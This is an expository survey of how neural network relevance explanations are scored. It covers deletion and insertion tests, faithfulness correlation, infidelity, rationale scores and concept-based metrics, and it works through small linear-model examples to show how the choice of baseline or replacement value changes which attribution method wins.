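# Evaluation metrics for neural network relevance explanations: baseline references and concept-based scores

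## What a relevance explanation is and what a score can test

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that studies why a trained model produced a particular output. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a class label, through millions of arithmetic steps, and a person cannot tell from those steps why it produced that output. A relevance explanation is an attempt to give the reason as a set of numbers, one for each part of the input or each concept that people can recognise. Each number represents how much that part or concept contributed to the output. An attribution method computes these numbers, called relevance, for input features. A pathologist might use them to check whether a diagnostic network relied on the tissue or on an artefact of the slide, a risk that Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) describe in their review *Explaining Deep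 Neural Networks and Beyond*.

Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods, and these methods give different explanations of the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that two methods ranked the features in the same order. This disagreement has created a demand for evaluation metrics, which are procedures for grading explanations. Much of the difficulty with these metrics is in knowing what they measure.

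Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, have a picture that makes most of this concrete. It shows a Pomeranian dog and a tennis ball. Their classifier, like most, computes a raw score for every class it knows, the logit $S_c$, and a final step called the softmax converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

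Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball and recorded the network's probability for the label "Pomeranian" at each position. The most likely label stayed the same at most positions, but when the square covered the dog's face, the probability fell steeply, and if the ball was still visible, the most likely label became "tennis ball". Colouring each position by the size of the fall gives a relevance map, in this case a heatmap that is hottest over the face.

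Explaining a class's logit differs from explaining its probability, because the probability also depends on the other classes' logits. Suppose a classifier with only two classes gives an image a Pomeranian logit of 3 and a tennis-ball logit of 1. The Pomeranian's probability is 0.88. If covering the ball lowers the ball's logit to 0, the Pomeranian's probability rises to 0.95, although its logit is still 3. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) encountered this problem in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* when they generated images to maximise a class. An optimiser can raise the class's probability just by lowering the other classes' scores, so they worked with logits. Sarpong and Commey's survey follows the same convention.

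### Eight attribution methods

Write $f(x)$ for the logit of the class in question, $x_i$ for the value of pixel $i$ and $R_i$ for its relevance.

Several methods start from the gradient, the rate at which $f$ changes as a pixel changes. Saliency, which Simonyan and colleagues introduced for these networks, is the gradient's magnitude, $R_i = |\partial f/\partial x_i|$ (for a colour image, the largest of the three channels). Gradient×Input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, $R_i = x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$. In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar and colleagues (2016) describe this product as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. SmoothGrad, from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the image, because gradients in deep networks are erratic. When Samek and colleagues fed a network successive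 video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the gradient of the "barbell" output fluctuated far more than the output itself.

A gradient also fails where the function goes flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the one-variable function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient method gives no credit to the only variable there is. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference input $x'$, for images usually all black, to the actual input:

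$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with $x' = 0$, the gradient is 1 for half of the line and 0 for the other half, and the distance is 2, so the relevance is 1, which equals the change in output. In general, the relevances sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

Occlusion and RISE use only the network's inputs and outputs. Occlusion covers a patch of the image with a grey square, and the patch's relevance is $f(x)$ minus the resulting output. RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) runs the network on many randomly masked copies of the image, and a pixel's relevance is the average output over the masks that leave it visible.

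The remaining two methods use the network's layers. Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), works at the last convolutional layer, whose channels respond to different patterns at different places in the image. It weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score and combines the weighted channels into a coarse map. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), describes a method that starts with the output score and redistributes it backwards one layer at a time, so that each neuron passes all the relevance it receives to the neurons below it.

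Some of the disagreement between methods remains even in a fully understood model, such as the linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + b$. Saliency gives $|w_i|$ and Gradient×Input gives $w_ix_i$, so a black pixel ($x_i = 0$) with a huge weight tops the Saliency ranking but gets zero from Gradient×Input. Both results are correct, because Saliency measures how sensitive the output is to a pixel, while Gradient×Input measures how much the pixel's present value adds to the output.

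### Concepts as regions and as directions

A pixel map shows which parts of an image are relevant, but the viewer has to guess which features in them matter. The hot spot on the Pomeranian's face could stand for the eyes, the fur texture or the outline of the muzzle. Concepts are meant to identify the feature, and they come in two forms.

In the simpler form, a concept is the region inside an outline that an annotator draws, for example around the dog's face.

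The other form lives inside the network. At any hidden layer, the network's response to an image is a list of numbers, its activations $a$, and one can treat the list as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. A concept is then a direction $v$ in that space. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, recount how Kim and colleagues first obtained such directions. They gathered images that show the concept and random images that do not, trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations, and took the vector perpendicular to the boundary. Later methods dispense with the hand-picked images. They look for a small dictionary of directions from which the activations can be approximately rebuilt,

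$$a \approx u_1v_1 + u_2v_2 + \dots + u_kv_k,$$

and a person names the directions afterwards by looking at the image patches that score highest on each. The coefficient $u_j$ is the concept activation, how strongly concept $j$ is present in this image.

A concept can be present in a network's activations without being important to its output. In Fel and colleagues' example of a St Bernard on a lawn, a "grass" direction may help a great deal to describe the activations even though the "St Bernard" output hardly depends on it. A concept explanation therefore also needs a measure of how much the output responds to the concept, called concept importance. TCAV, Kim and colleagues' measure, computes this from the gradient of the output along the concept's direction. Fel and colleagues show that most of the attribution methods above can also measure concept importance when $u_j$ replaces the pixel.

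### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They give the example of a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and is then attached to a classifier. It will produce plausible sentences, but there is no guarantee that they have anything to do with the classifier. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because people will act on it.

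The mistake is easy to make with images because a map that highlights the object looks correct. But a network may detect cows by the grass they stand on, as Petsiuk and colleagues point out, and then a faithful map highlights the grass. Likewise, if a network recognises a car partly from the road, a score that counts relevance inside a box around the car will penalise an explanation for correctly highlighting the road.

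A score can also measure a property of the map alone, rather than anything about the object or the network. Samek and colleagues use the size of a map's compressed file to measure how easy the map is to read. On the VGG-16 network, the files were about 698 bytes for Occlusion and 5,795 for Integrated Gradients. Simpler maps may well be easier for people to read, but the same map would get the same score if it came from a different network.

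Faithfulness usually can't be tested by comparing an explanation with the true one, because the true one isn't available. Samek and colleagues observe that an expert could write it down only by understanding how the network arrives at its output, which is what the explanation was supposed to provide. On a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, for example, Integrated Gradients puts relevance on the leaf as well as on the insect. The network may use the leaf, or the method may have put relevance where none belongs, and the map alone doesn't show which. Altering the image to find out adds a third possibility, that the output changes just because the altered image looks like nothing in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that no empirical test they could think of told these possibilities apart, and chose their method by axioms instead.

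Most of the field has continued to test explanations using indirect measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, reports that the measures used for language models also rest on different assumptions, and that their results vary with the task and the model.

Small, transparent models supply part of the missing ground truth. A linear model's weights can be read directly, but a pixel's contribution is undefined until someone specifies what the pixel's absence would look like. Sarpong and Commey make the general claim that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

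### Three things called "baseline"

Researchers usually call the specification of absence a "baseline", but they also use that word for two other things. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, complain that papers in this field use one term for different quantities. Their complaint is about properties such as robustness and fidelity, but it applies just as much to "baseline".

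In Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), *Back to the Baseline*, the baseline is part of the metric. Many metrics remove the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and record how the output changes. The deletion score works this way, while the insertion score restores pixels instead. The removed pixels must be filled with something, such as black, the dataset mean or noise, and a clearer name for this baseline is the replacement value. For Sundararajan and colleagues, the baseline is the reference input, the $x'$ in Integrated Gradients, which is part of the attribution method whether or not the result is scored. When Samek and colleagues report that every method they tried beats "a random explanation baseline", they mean a control explanation, a map that carries no information about the network and that any decent method should outperform.

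Suppose a model takes two pixels and computes the logit $f(x) = x_1 + 3x_2$, with $x_1 = 0.9$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Integrated Gradients with a black reference input gives the pixels relevances of 0.9 and 1.5, so pixel 2 ranks first. One way to score this ranking is to remove the top pixel and measure how far the logit falls, using the removal of a randomly chosen pixel as the control.

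| Replacement value in the metric | Fall after removing the top-ranked pixel | Average fall after removing a random pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0 | 0.2 |

With black replacement, the explanation beats the control. With grey replacement, it does worse than chance, because pixel 2 is already mid-grey and replacing it changes nothing. A paper could report these results truthfully while using "baseline" for the zero reference input of Integrated Gradients, the control and the replacement value, but readers would have to work out which meaning applied each time.

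Integrated Gradients is faithful to this model despite its poor score in the second row. The relevances 0.9 and 1.5 are exactly what each pixel adds relative to black, but the metric measured the effect of changing each pixel to grey. Changing the reference input to grey would fix the score, since the relevances would become 0.4 and 0. This would only make the method and the metric represent a missing pixel in the same way, without showing whether black or grey is right for the model. Picard and colleagues show more generally that, for linear models, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and RISE get the best possible deletion score if the replacement is zero, while Saliency and SmoothGrad do if the metric adds uniform noise instead.

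### Concepts in scoring

Concepts enter the scoring of explanations in three ways, and the Pomeranian will do for all of them.

Pixel maps can be scored against regions that a person has marked. For example, an annotator outlines a dog's face, and the score is either the share of relevance that falls inside the outline or whether the most relevant pixel does. This score directly measures agreement with the annotator. It is evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that there is independent reason to think the network uses the face.

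A metric can also remove concepts. The tester either paints over the face in the image or sets the coefficient $u_j$ of the "face" direction in a hidden layer to zero and runs the rest of the network on the altered activations. If the explanation ranked "face" as the most important concept, removing it should lower the logit more than removing "grass" does. Zero is a replacement value chosen to represent a missing concept, just as black is for a missing pixel.

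The remaining use does not remove anything. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, compute a prediction from the concept activations and importances with a fixed rule, the surrogate. The score is the gap between that prediction and the network's own output. They want the rule to be as simple as possible because it represents the mental arithmetic a person must do to get from the explanation to the prediction. Suppose the explanation for the Pomeranian lists "face" with activation 0.8 and importance 5, and "fur" with activation 0.5 and importance 2. Multiplying each activation by its importance and adding the results gives 5.0. If the network's logit is 5.2, the two concepts account for nearly all of it. If it is 9, the explanation omits or misstates almost half of what produced the output.

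## Scoring an explanation by removing inputs

If an explanation ranks a feature near the top, removing that feature should change the output a lot, and removing a feature near the bottom should hardly matter. All the scores in this section use that reasoning, but it doesn't specify how many features to remove at once, in what order, or whether to compare the changes with the explanation's ranking or its numerical values. Researchers have made these choices differently, and their scores can lead to different judgments of the same explanation.

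### Pixel-flipping, deletion and insertion

Bach, Binder and colleagues devised an early version of the test to go with layer-wise relevance propagation. The pixels in their images had only two possible values, so they could flip the most relevant ones and watch the output, and the test became known as pixel-flipping. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs, where a pixel has no opposite value to flip to. The procedure is:

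1. Rank the pixels, or small blocks of pixels, by relevance.
2. Put the replacement value in place of the top-ranked one.
3. Run the network on the altered image and record its output for the class it originally predicted.
4. Do the same with the next pixel in the ranking, keeping the earlier replacements in place.
5. Plot the outputs against the amount removed and take the area.

Samek and colleagues replaced blocks of 9×9 pixels with random values and stopped after 100 blocks, which is 15.7% of the image. They wanted a block to count as relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowered the output, so they repeated the process ten times with fresh random values. Their score is the area over the curve:

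$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $L$ is the number of replacements, and the angle brackets denote the average over all images. A higher score is better. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored highest on all three of the paper's image collections.

The deletion score takes the area under the curve instead, so lower is better. Petsiuk and colleagues record the class's probability as they set pixels to a constant value, until nothing of the image remains. For insertion, they start from a blurred copy of the image and restore the original pixels, most relevant first. They blur the image because shapes on a plain canvas can themselves be evidence for a class. For example, an oval patch of restored pixels may look like a balloon to the classifier. They don't blur for deletion because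 a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. On ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM.

*Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions studies that stopped the curve early, using only 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. Scores from different cut-offs aren't comparable, since a short curve covers only the top of the ranking.

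As an example, let $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2 - x_3$, with the input $x = (1, 3, 1)$ and zero as the replacement value. The features contribute 2, 3 and −1 to the output of 4. Gradient×Input returns these contributions, so it ranks the features in the order (2, 1, 3). The gradient is (2, 1, −1), which gives the order (1, 2, 3). Saliency uses the gradient's magnitudes, (2, 1, 1), so features 2 and 3 tie, and the order is (1, 3, 2) if the software puts feature 3 first. The table gives the sum of the outputs after each of the three steps, as a simple stand-in for the area.

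| Order | Outputs as features go | Deletion | Outputs as features return | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 3) | 1, −1, 0 | 0 | 3, 5, 4 | 12 |
| (1, 2, 3) | 2, −1, 0 | 1 | 2, 5, 4 | 11 |
| (1, 3, 2) | 2, 3, 0 | 5 | 2, 1, 4 | 7 |

The average over all six orders is 4 for deletion and 8 for insertion, so an unlucky tie-break alone can take Saliency from nearly perfect to worse than chance.

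Deletion and insertion add up to 12 in every row because the model is additive. Restoring a feature reverses the change in output caused by removing it, so the two outputs at each step sum to $f(x) + f(0) = 4$. For such a model, insertion adds no information beyond deletion. In a neural network it can, because features interact. For example, if a network needs only one of a bicycle's two wheels to recognise it, restoring one wheel brings back the whole output, but deleting one wheel changes nothing.

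Some researchers prefer deletion when the two scores disagree. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) argues that the first few steps largely determine both scores, and that deletion uses images close to the original in those steps while insertion uses nearly blank images. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) makes the same argument and adds that sharp maps do better on deletion, while spread-out maps do better on insertion because they bring in secondary evidence sooner.

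The point about the first steps seems right, though a full deletion curve also ends at an empty canvas. The preference is also convenient for both papers, because each introduces a new attribution method and RISE does well on insertion in both. In *Look at the Variance!*, RISE beats the paper's own method in all four insertion comparisons.

### Scores that use the numbers themselves

Deletion, insertion and AOPC depend only on the order of the features, so multiplying every relevance by ten or replacing the relevances with ranks doesn't change the scores. But many attribution methods are meant to provide more than an order. Completeness, for example, concerns the sum of the relevances, so these metrics can't test it.

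Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define a score that uses the sizes. The tester picks a set $S$ of features at random, adds up their relevances, sets those features to the replacement value $\bar{x}$, and records the fall in the output. After many sets of the same size, the score is the correlation between the sums and the falls:

$$\mu_F = \operatorname*{corr}_{S}\Big(\sum_{i \in S} R_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{[x_S = \bar{x}_S]})\Big)$$

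This score is called faithfulness correlation, and its best value is 1. An image has too many sets of pixels to try them all, so in practice the score is an estimate, which Bhatt and colleagues warn may be inaccurate.

In the three-feature model, removing features 1, 2 and 3 one at a time lowers the output by 2, 3 and −1. Gradient×Input gives exactly these values, so its faithfulness correlation is 1. The gradient, (2, 1, −1), scores 0.84. An invented explanation with relevances (1, 100, 0) ranks the features in the order 2, 1, 3, so its deletion and insertion scores are perfect, but its correlation is only 0.70. It therefore scores better than the gradient on deletion but worse on faithfulness correlation.

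Adding the same constant to every relevance doesn't change the correlation, because the total relevance of sets of equal size changes by the same amount. The explanation (12, 13, 9) therefore scores a perfect 1, even though it gives a large positive relevance to feature 3, which lowers the output.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, close this gap by replacing the correlation with a squared error. They subtract a random perturbation $I$ from the input, use the explanation to predict the change in output, and compare:

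$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^\top R - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

A lower score is better. The product $I^\top R$ multiplies each relevance by the amount taken off its feature, so the relevances need to be per unit of change. In the three-feature model, setting $x_2$ to zero means subtracting 3. The gradient predicts a fall of 3 × 1 = 3, which is correct. Gradient×Input gives feature 2 a relevance of 3, which is exactly its contribution, but the formula multiplies this by 3 again and predicts a fall of 9, for a squared error of 36. To score contributions, the tester should add up the relevances of the removed features without multiplying them again. Gradient×Input is then exact and the gradient is wrong. Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing the two kinds of explanation separately.

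They also work out which explanation gets the lowest infidelity. Write $IG(I)$ for the average gradient along the straight line from $x - I$ to $x$. The change in output equals $I^\top IG(I)$, so minimising infidelity is a least-squares problem, and its solution is

$$R^* = \Big(\int I I^\top d\mu_I\Big)^{-1} \int I I^\top\, IG(I)\, d\mu_I,$$

where $\mu_I$ is the distribution of perturbations. In words, the best explanation is a weighted average of integrated gradients, and the weights depend on the perturbations the tester chose.

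In simple cases, we can find the best-scoring explanation without the general formula. If the tester changes one feature by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, the error is zero when $R_i$ equals the change in output divided by $\epsilon$, which is the gradient. If the tester sets one feature to zero, the error is zero when $R_i x_i$ equals the resulting fall in output, which is the Occlusion value for that feature. The choice of perturbation therefore largely determines which method scores best. This isn't a flaw if there is a reason for the choice. For images, Yeh and colleagues remove square patches because removing scattered pixels loses little information while their neighbours remain.

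### Rationales in text

Explanations of text classifiers often come without numbers. A rationale is a set of words that supposedly supports the output. To score rationales, DeYoung and colleagues proposed comprehensiveness and sufficiency in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of text datasets in which annotators have marked the supporting words. Let $s$ be the probability of the predicted class, $x^{\setminus R}$ the text without the rationale $R$, and $x^{R}$ the rationale alone:

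$$\text{COMP} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{SUFF} = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because removing it changes the prediction a lot, and low sufficiency, because keeping only the rationale changes the prediction little. The tester can also score an attribution method by treating its $k$ highest-ranked words as the rationale. The scores then depend only on which words are in the top $k$, not on their order.

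Suppose a classifier gives the film review "dull, tedious and hardly exciting" a 0.95 probability of being negative. The word "dull" alone gets 0.90, and the review without it also gets 0.90, because "tedious" is still there. "Hardly" alone gets 0.55. Without it, the review ends in "tedious and exciting", and the probability drops to 0.70.

| Rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
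|---|---|---|
| "dull" | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "hardly" | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Comprehensiveness favours "hardly" and sufficiency favours "dull", and both results describe the classifier correctly. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They conclude that the choice of score needs to be justified by the setting in which people will use the explanation, and isn't a neutral matter of measurement.

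The case study is credit, where lenders in the United States must tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the decision. An applicant might have two problems on file, each enough for a refusal. A notice that lists only one of them scores very well on sufficiency. But it scores poorly on comprehensiveness, because if she fixes that problem and applies again, the lender will still turn her down.

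### Small changes and removals

As in the linear model of the previous section, the gradient and Gradient×Input rank the three features differently because the gradient gives the effect of a small change in a feature, while Gradient×Input gives the effect of setting the feature to zero.

Samek and colleagues' 2020 review describes a network that predicts the strength of concrete. The network predicts that a certain mix will be weak, and the explanation attributes this partly to the low amount of cement. An engineer needs the contributions to understand why the prediction is low, but the gradient would be more useful for choosing which ingredient to adjust slightly.

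Deletion tests measure the effect of removing inputs, while a gradient measures the effect of changing them slightly, so a correct gradient can score badly. In 2015 experiments by Samek and colleagues, gradient maps did worse than a random order on one of three image datasets. They attributed this partly to the difference in what gradients measure. But the classifier had been trained on a different dataset, which may have made its gradients unreliable on these photographs, so the result doesn't separate the two possible causes.

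Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, have cleaner evidence because they included linear models, whose gradient is the list of weights. Even on those models, the gradient's removal score was only marginally better than that of random numbers. They also prove that, under mild conditions, any method whose relevances add up to the change in output for every set of removed features gets the best possible removal score.

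The main problem is that a deletion test can penalise a correct gradient when a feature is negative. Change the first feature of the example from 1 to −1, so that $x = (-1, 3, 1)$ and the output is 0. The gradient is still (2, 1, −1), so increasing $x_1$ still raises the output. But setting $x_1$ to zero now increases it, which raises the output by 2. A deletion test penalises the explanation for this, since removing the top-ranked feature should have lowered the output. The gradient's order scores 1, compared with an average of 0 over all orders and −5 for the best order. This situation is common in standardised data, where zero is the mean and many values lie below it.

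The Directed Prediction Change corrects the signs. At step $t$, which replaces feature $i$, it is

$$\text{DPC}_t = \operatorname{sign}(R_i)\cdot \operatorname{sign}(\Delta x_i)\cdot \big[f(x^{(t)}) - f(x^{(t-1)})\big],$$

where $\Delta x_i$ is the change the replacement makes to the feature. The result is positive whenever the output moves in the direction the gradient predicts. In the example the three steps give 2, 3 and 1, so the gradient now gets credit for every feature. The final score compares the most-relevant-first order with its reverse and gives early steps more weight.

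Iselborn and colleagues computed the score for 4,744 explanations from seven algorithms, each run with many settings. They used a linear model and a deep network on credit records, and another of each on photographs of skin lesions. Under this score, the gradient became the best method on the linear models. The obvious comparison is infidelity with small random noise, which also measures the response to small changes. Without LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around the input, the rank correlations between the two scores were −0.71 and −0.57 for the linear models and −0.42 for both deep networks. Low infidelity is good, so negative values mean that the scores agree. For LIME alone, the correlations were much less consistent, at −0.83 and −0.64 on two of the models, −0.07 on a third, and +0.70 on the deep network for credit records.

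Iselborn and colleagues attribute the mismatches to infidelity, since its values for LIME lay in a very narrow range and it gave some near-empty explanations the worst scores. They may be right, but they had no independent ground truth for the deep networks to check this. The new score is clearly faster, by about ten times at the median, because it needed only 40 runs of the model per image and involves no random sampling, while infidelity needed 640 runs to give stable results.

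The test still replaces each feature completely, which is a limitation for deep networks. In a linear model, a large change to a feature moves the output in the same direction as a small one, but in a deep network it may not. Images are also difficult because each step replaces a whole patch, in which some pixel values may increase while others decrease. Iselborn and colleagues acknowledge that the score is less accurate on images and suggest trying smaller perturbations.

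### Controlling how much the mask retains

Deletion removes the same number of pixels for every attribution method at each step. Some recent scores for language models lack this safeguard.

Removing words outright leaves broken sentences unlike anything in the training text, so Zhao and Shan proposed softer versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency in 2024. They scale each word's relevance $s_i$ to lie between 0 and 1 and treat it as a probability. For soft sufficiency (Soft-NS), each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, survives with probability $s_i$ and otherwise becomes zero. For soft comprehensiveness (Soft-NC), it survives with probability $1 - s_i$. If $\Delta$ is the distance between the model's next-word probabilities before and after the masking, and $\Delta_0$ is that distance when every embedding is zero, the scores are

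$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\; \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}.$$

Higher scores are better on both the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method can score better by assigning larger relevances. In the sufficiency test, the expected number of words kept is the sum of the relevances, so such a method keeps more of the text and the model's output stays closer to the original. In the comprehensiveness test, the same method removes more of the text, which should also raise its score.

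They checked this on film reviews with Llama, a decoder-only model, which means it writes each token from the ones before it.

| Explanation | Expected words retained | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Grad-ELLM (Huang and Chan's own method) | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

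Random numbers scored better on sufficiency than every established method in the table, which is hard to explain except by the 80 words. The evidence that the number of words also affects comprehensiveness is weaker, because random numbers removed about four times as many words as Saliency and still scored slightly lower.

Their correction raises every relevance to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

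$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of words. If three words have relevances 0.4, 0.2 and 0.15, the mask keeps 0.75 words on average. For a target of one half, it should keep 1.5, so $\alpha$ is about 0.48 and the relevances become roughly 0.64, 0.46 and 0.40. This rescaling preserves the order of the words and makes every method keep the same expected number of them. Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve. The sizes of the original relevances still affect the mask. Another method with relevances of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 already meets the target of one half, and its mask favours the first word more strongly.

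With the correction, random numbers fall to last place on sufficiency, averaged over five datasets, for both Llama and Mistral. No method is clearly best. Grad-ELLM has the best average comprehensiveness with both models, but with one of them its lead depends on BoolQ, a question-answering dataset where the scores are several times larger than elsewhere. Over the other four datasets with that model, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55, while Value Zeroing and the model's raw attention weights both average 0.57.

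Random numbers also remain competitive on comprehensiveness, beating at least two of the attribution methods with each model. Huang and Chan report that the methods beat random numbers only when the target is above about one half. They don't know whether the models need that much context to do the task or whether the methods rank the wrong words highest.

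## How the replacement value changes which method wins

Every deletion test on the three-feature model so far has set the removed feature to zero, and Gradient×Input got the best possible score. Other methods win when the replacement value is different, and in a linear model we can use simple algebra to predict which method will win.

Take $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$, and let $r_i$ be the replacement value for feature $i$. Replacing the feature lowers the output by

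$$c_i = w_i(x_i - r_i).$$

Features in a linear model don't interact, so this fall is the same whichever features have already gone. If the tester removes features in the order $u_1, u_2, \dots, u_d$, the outputs after each step add up to

$$d\,f(x) - \sum_{j=1}^{d} (d-j+1)\,c_{u_j}.$$

The fall in output from removing the first feature counts $d$ times, because all the later outputs lack that feature too, while the fall from removing the last counts once. Removing features in order of $c_i$, from highest to lowest, therefore gives the lowest deletion score, because it puts the biggest falls first.

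In the three-feature model, $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2 - x_3$ with $x = (1, 3, 1)$, replacing each feature in turn with zero makes the output fall by 2, 3 and −1. Suppose the tester instead uses $r = (0, 2.5, 2)$, which could be the features' averages in some dataset. The falls are now 2, 0.5 and 1. Feature 2 hardly matters because its value of 3 is close to its replacement, 2.5. Feature 3 has a negative weight, so raising it from 1 to 2 lowers the output.

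| Order of removal | Deletion score with $r = (0, 0, 0)$ | Deletion score with $r = (0, 2.5, 2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 3) | 0 | 5.5 |
| (1, 2, 3) | 1 | 4 |
| (1, 3, 2) | 5 | 3.5 |
| Average of all six orders | 4 | 5 |

Gradient×Input's order, (2, 1, 3), falls from the best possible score to worse than chance. The new winner is the order that Saliency produced through an unlucky tie-break, so a method can win by accident. Scores that use the sizes of the relevances have the same problem. If the tester removes one feature at a time, the faithfulness correlation of Gradient×Input drops from 1 to −0.05.

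### Matching the reference input to the replacement value

In a linear model, Integrated Gradients with reference input $x'$ gives feature $i$ a relevance of $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, which is $c_i$ with $x'$ in place of $r$. If the reference input equals the metric's replacement value, the method returns exactly the falls that the metric measures, so no other order of the features can score better. With $x' = (0, 2.5, 2)$, Integrated Gradients gives relevances of 2, 0.5 and 1 and gets the winning score of 3.5 in the table.

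Occlusion behaves the same way if it covers features with $r$. So does RISE if its masks replace hidden features with $r$, because each relevance is then half of $c_i$ plus a constant shared by all features. If a benchmark compares Integrated Gradients with a black reference input against Occlusion with a grey square, and removes pixels by painting them grey, no method can outscore Occlusion on any linear model.

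The proposition from Picard and colleagues about zero replacement is the special case $r = 0$, and it holds. (Their proof gives Integrated Gradients half its true value, but halving every relevance doesn't change the order.)

Their companion proposition, about Saliency and SmoothGrad, appears to have the wrong sign. It concerns a metric that adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to a feature instead of overwriting it. According to the proposition, the best order ranks features by weight, highest first. The noise averages ½, so adding it to feature $i$ changes the output by $w_i/2$ on average, which raises the output if the weight is positive. Deletion gives better scores when the output falls early, so the best order should start with the lowest weight. In the three-feature model, the gradient's order (1, 2, 3) gives average outputs of 5, 5.5 and 5, for a total of 15.5, the worst score of any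 order. The reverse order gives 3.5, 4 and 5, for a total of 12.5, the best score.

In both proofs, Picard and colleagues try to minimise a sum in which earlier features have larger multipliers, but they pick the order that maximises it. In the proof for zero replacement, they also drop a minus sign, so the two errors cancel. The proof for added noise involves no minus sign, so the ordering error reverses the result.

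The signed gradient gives the best order if the tester subtracts the same amount from every feature, because $c_i$ is then a fixed multiple of $w_i$. Saliency ignores the sign, so it can still order the features wrongly when some weights are negative. If the tester instead adds noise that averages zero, all orders have the same expected score on a linear model, so the test can't rank the methods.

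Picard and colleagues wanted to show that even a linear model has no single best explanation under deletion. The derivation with a general $r$ confirms this without the faulty proposition, so their criticism of the deletion score still holds. Their experiments don't rely on the proposition either, since the noise they use overwrites pixels.

### Rankings on real networks

In a deep network, the effect of replacing a feature depends on what else is missing, so we can no longer use the algebra to predict which method wins. The replacement value can still change the output greatly. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, took a photograph that a network classified as an Eskimo dog with 83% probability, divided it into segments and hid all but one. The probability fell to 9% when they painted the hidden segments black, but only to 77% when they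 filled each hidden segment with its own average colour.

The average colours leave a coarse copy of the photograph, including the edges between segments. Smaller segments make the copy better, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. A deletion test with this replacement would provide little information about any explanation of that photograph, because the probability can barely fall.

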